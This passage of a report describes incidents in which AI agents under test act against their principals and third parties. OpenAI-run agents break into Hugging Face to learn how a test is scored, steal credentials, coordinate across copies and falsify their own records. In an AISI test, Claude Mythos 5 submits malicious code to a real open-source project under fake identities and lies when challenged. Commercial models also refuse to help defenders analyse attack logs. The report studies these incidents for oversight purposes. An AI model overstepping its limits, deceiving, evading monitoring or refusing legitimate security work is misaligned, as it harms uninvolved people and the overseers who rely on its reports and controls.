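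Few criminals would have gone to this much trouble to learn how a test is scored, because nobody would pay them for it. The intrusion is good evidence that an AI may attack a target that has little to offer a criminal. The agents collected passwords and storage space because these helped with the test, so the intrusion isn't evidence that they wanted power or money for their own sake.

The incident also provides some evidence that copies can coordinate, though far from perfectly. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. But one agent complained that other agents' programs were blocking its work and that they had ignored requests to pause, and some agents refused to take part. The investigators relied heavily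 on AI to read the records, so their counts are approximate.

Hugging Face's security staff stopped the activity on their systems before they knew whose AI was responsible. Their monitoring uses a language model to pick out serious alerts, and it flagged the break-in. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Their response wasn't the only reason the activity stopped, because many of the agents' test runs had also ended on 12 July. Staff tried to use commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

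OpenAI was slower. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, after other agents had attacked the company's own research systems. The next day, OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face and blocked the test. By 23 July, it had shut down nearly all work with the model's family, and on 29 July it found one remaining version.

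OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved that monitoring after studying this incident, so a different attack might be harder to spot. Agents had also found a way to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software project

Later that month, AISI asked seven models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the test and acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes. The other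 involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by attacking a real, unrelated open-source project that it apparently thought was connected to the test. The agent proposed a change containing malicious code, invented people to support it and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second fake account to back up the denial.

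The agent gained almost nothing. A maintainer rejected the change. The programmer Willison (2026) notes in *Incident Report*, citing AISI's technical report, that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and that the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm and repeated that conclusion in October after further investigation (AISI, 2026).

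Human caution stopped the attack on the project, but not the agent. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI didn't notice it until 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI then ended all the runs within an hour. One agent had left behind accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. An agent that broke into a system could do the same, so that other agents could keep using its access after it stopped.

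In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible without going outside its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The agent may not have understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people, so confusion about the test is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

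Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as severe. Only 9.2 million of the records showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, so four in 481 million isn't the chance that an AI will attack when it has the opportunity. Anthropic's first search had also missed one of the four cases, because it left out a set of records that turned out to involve internet access.
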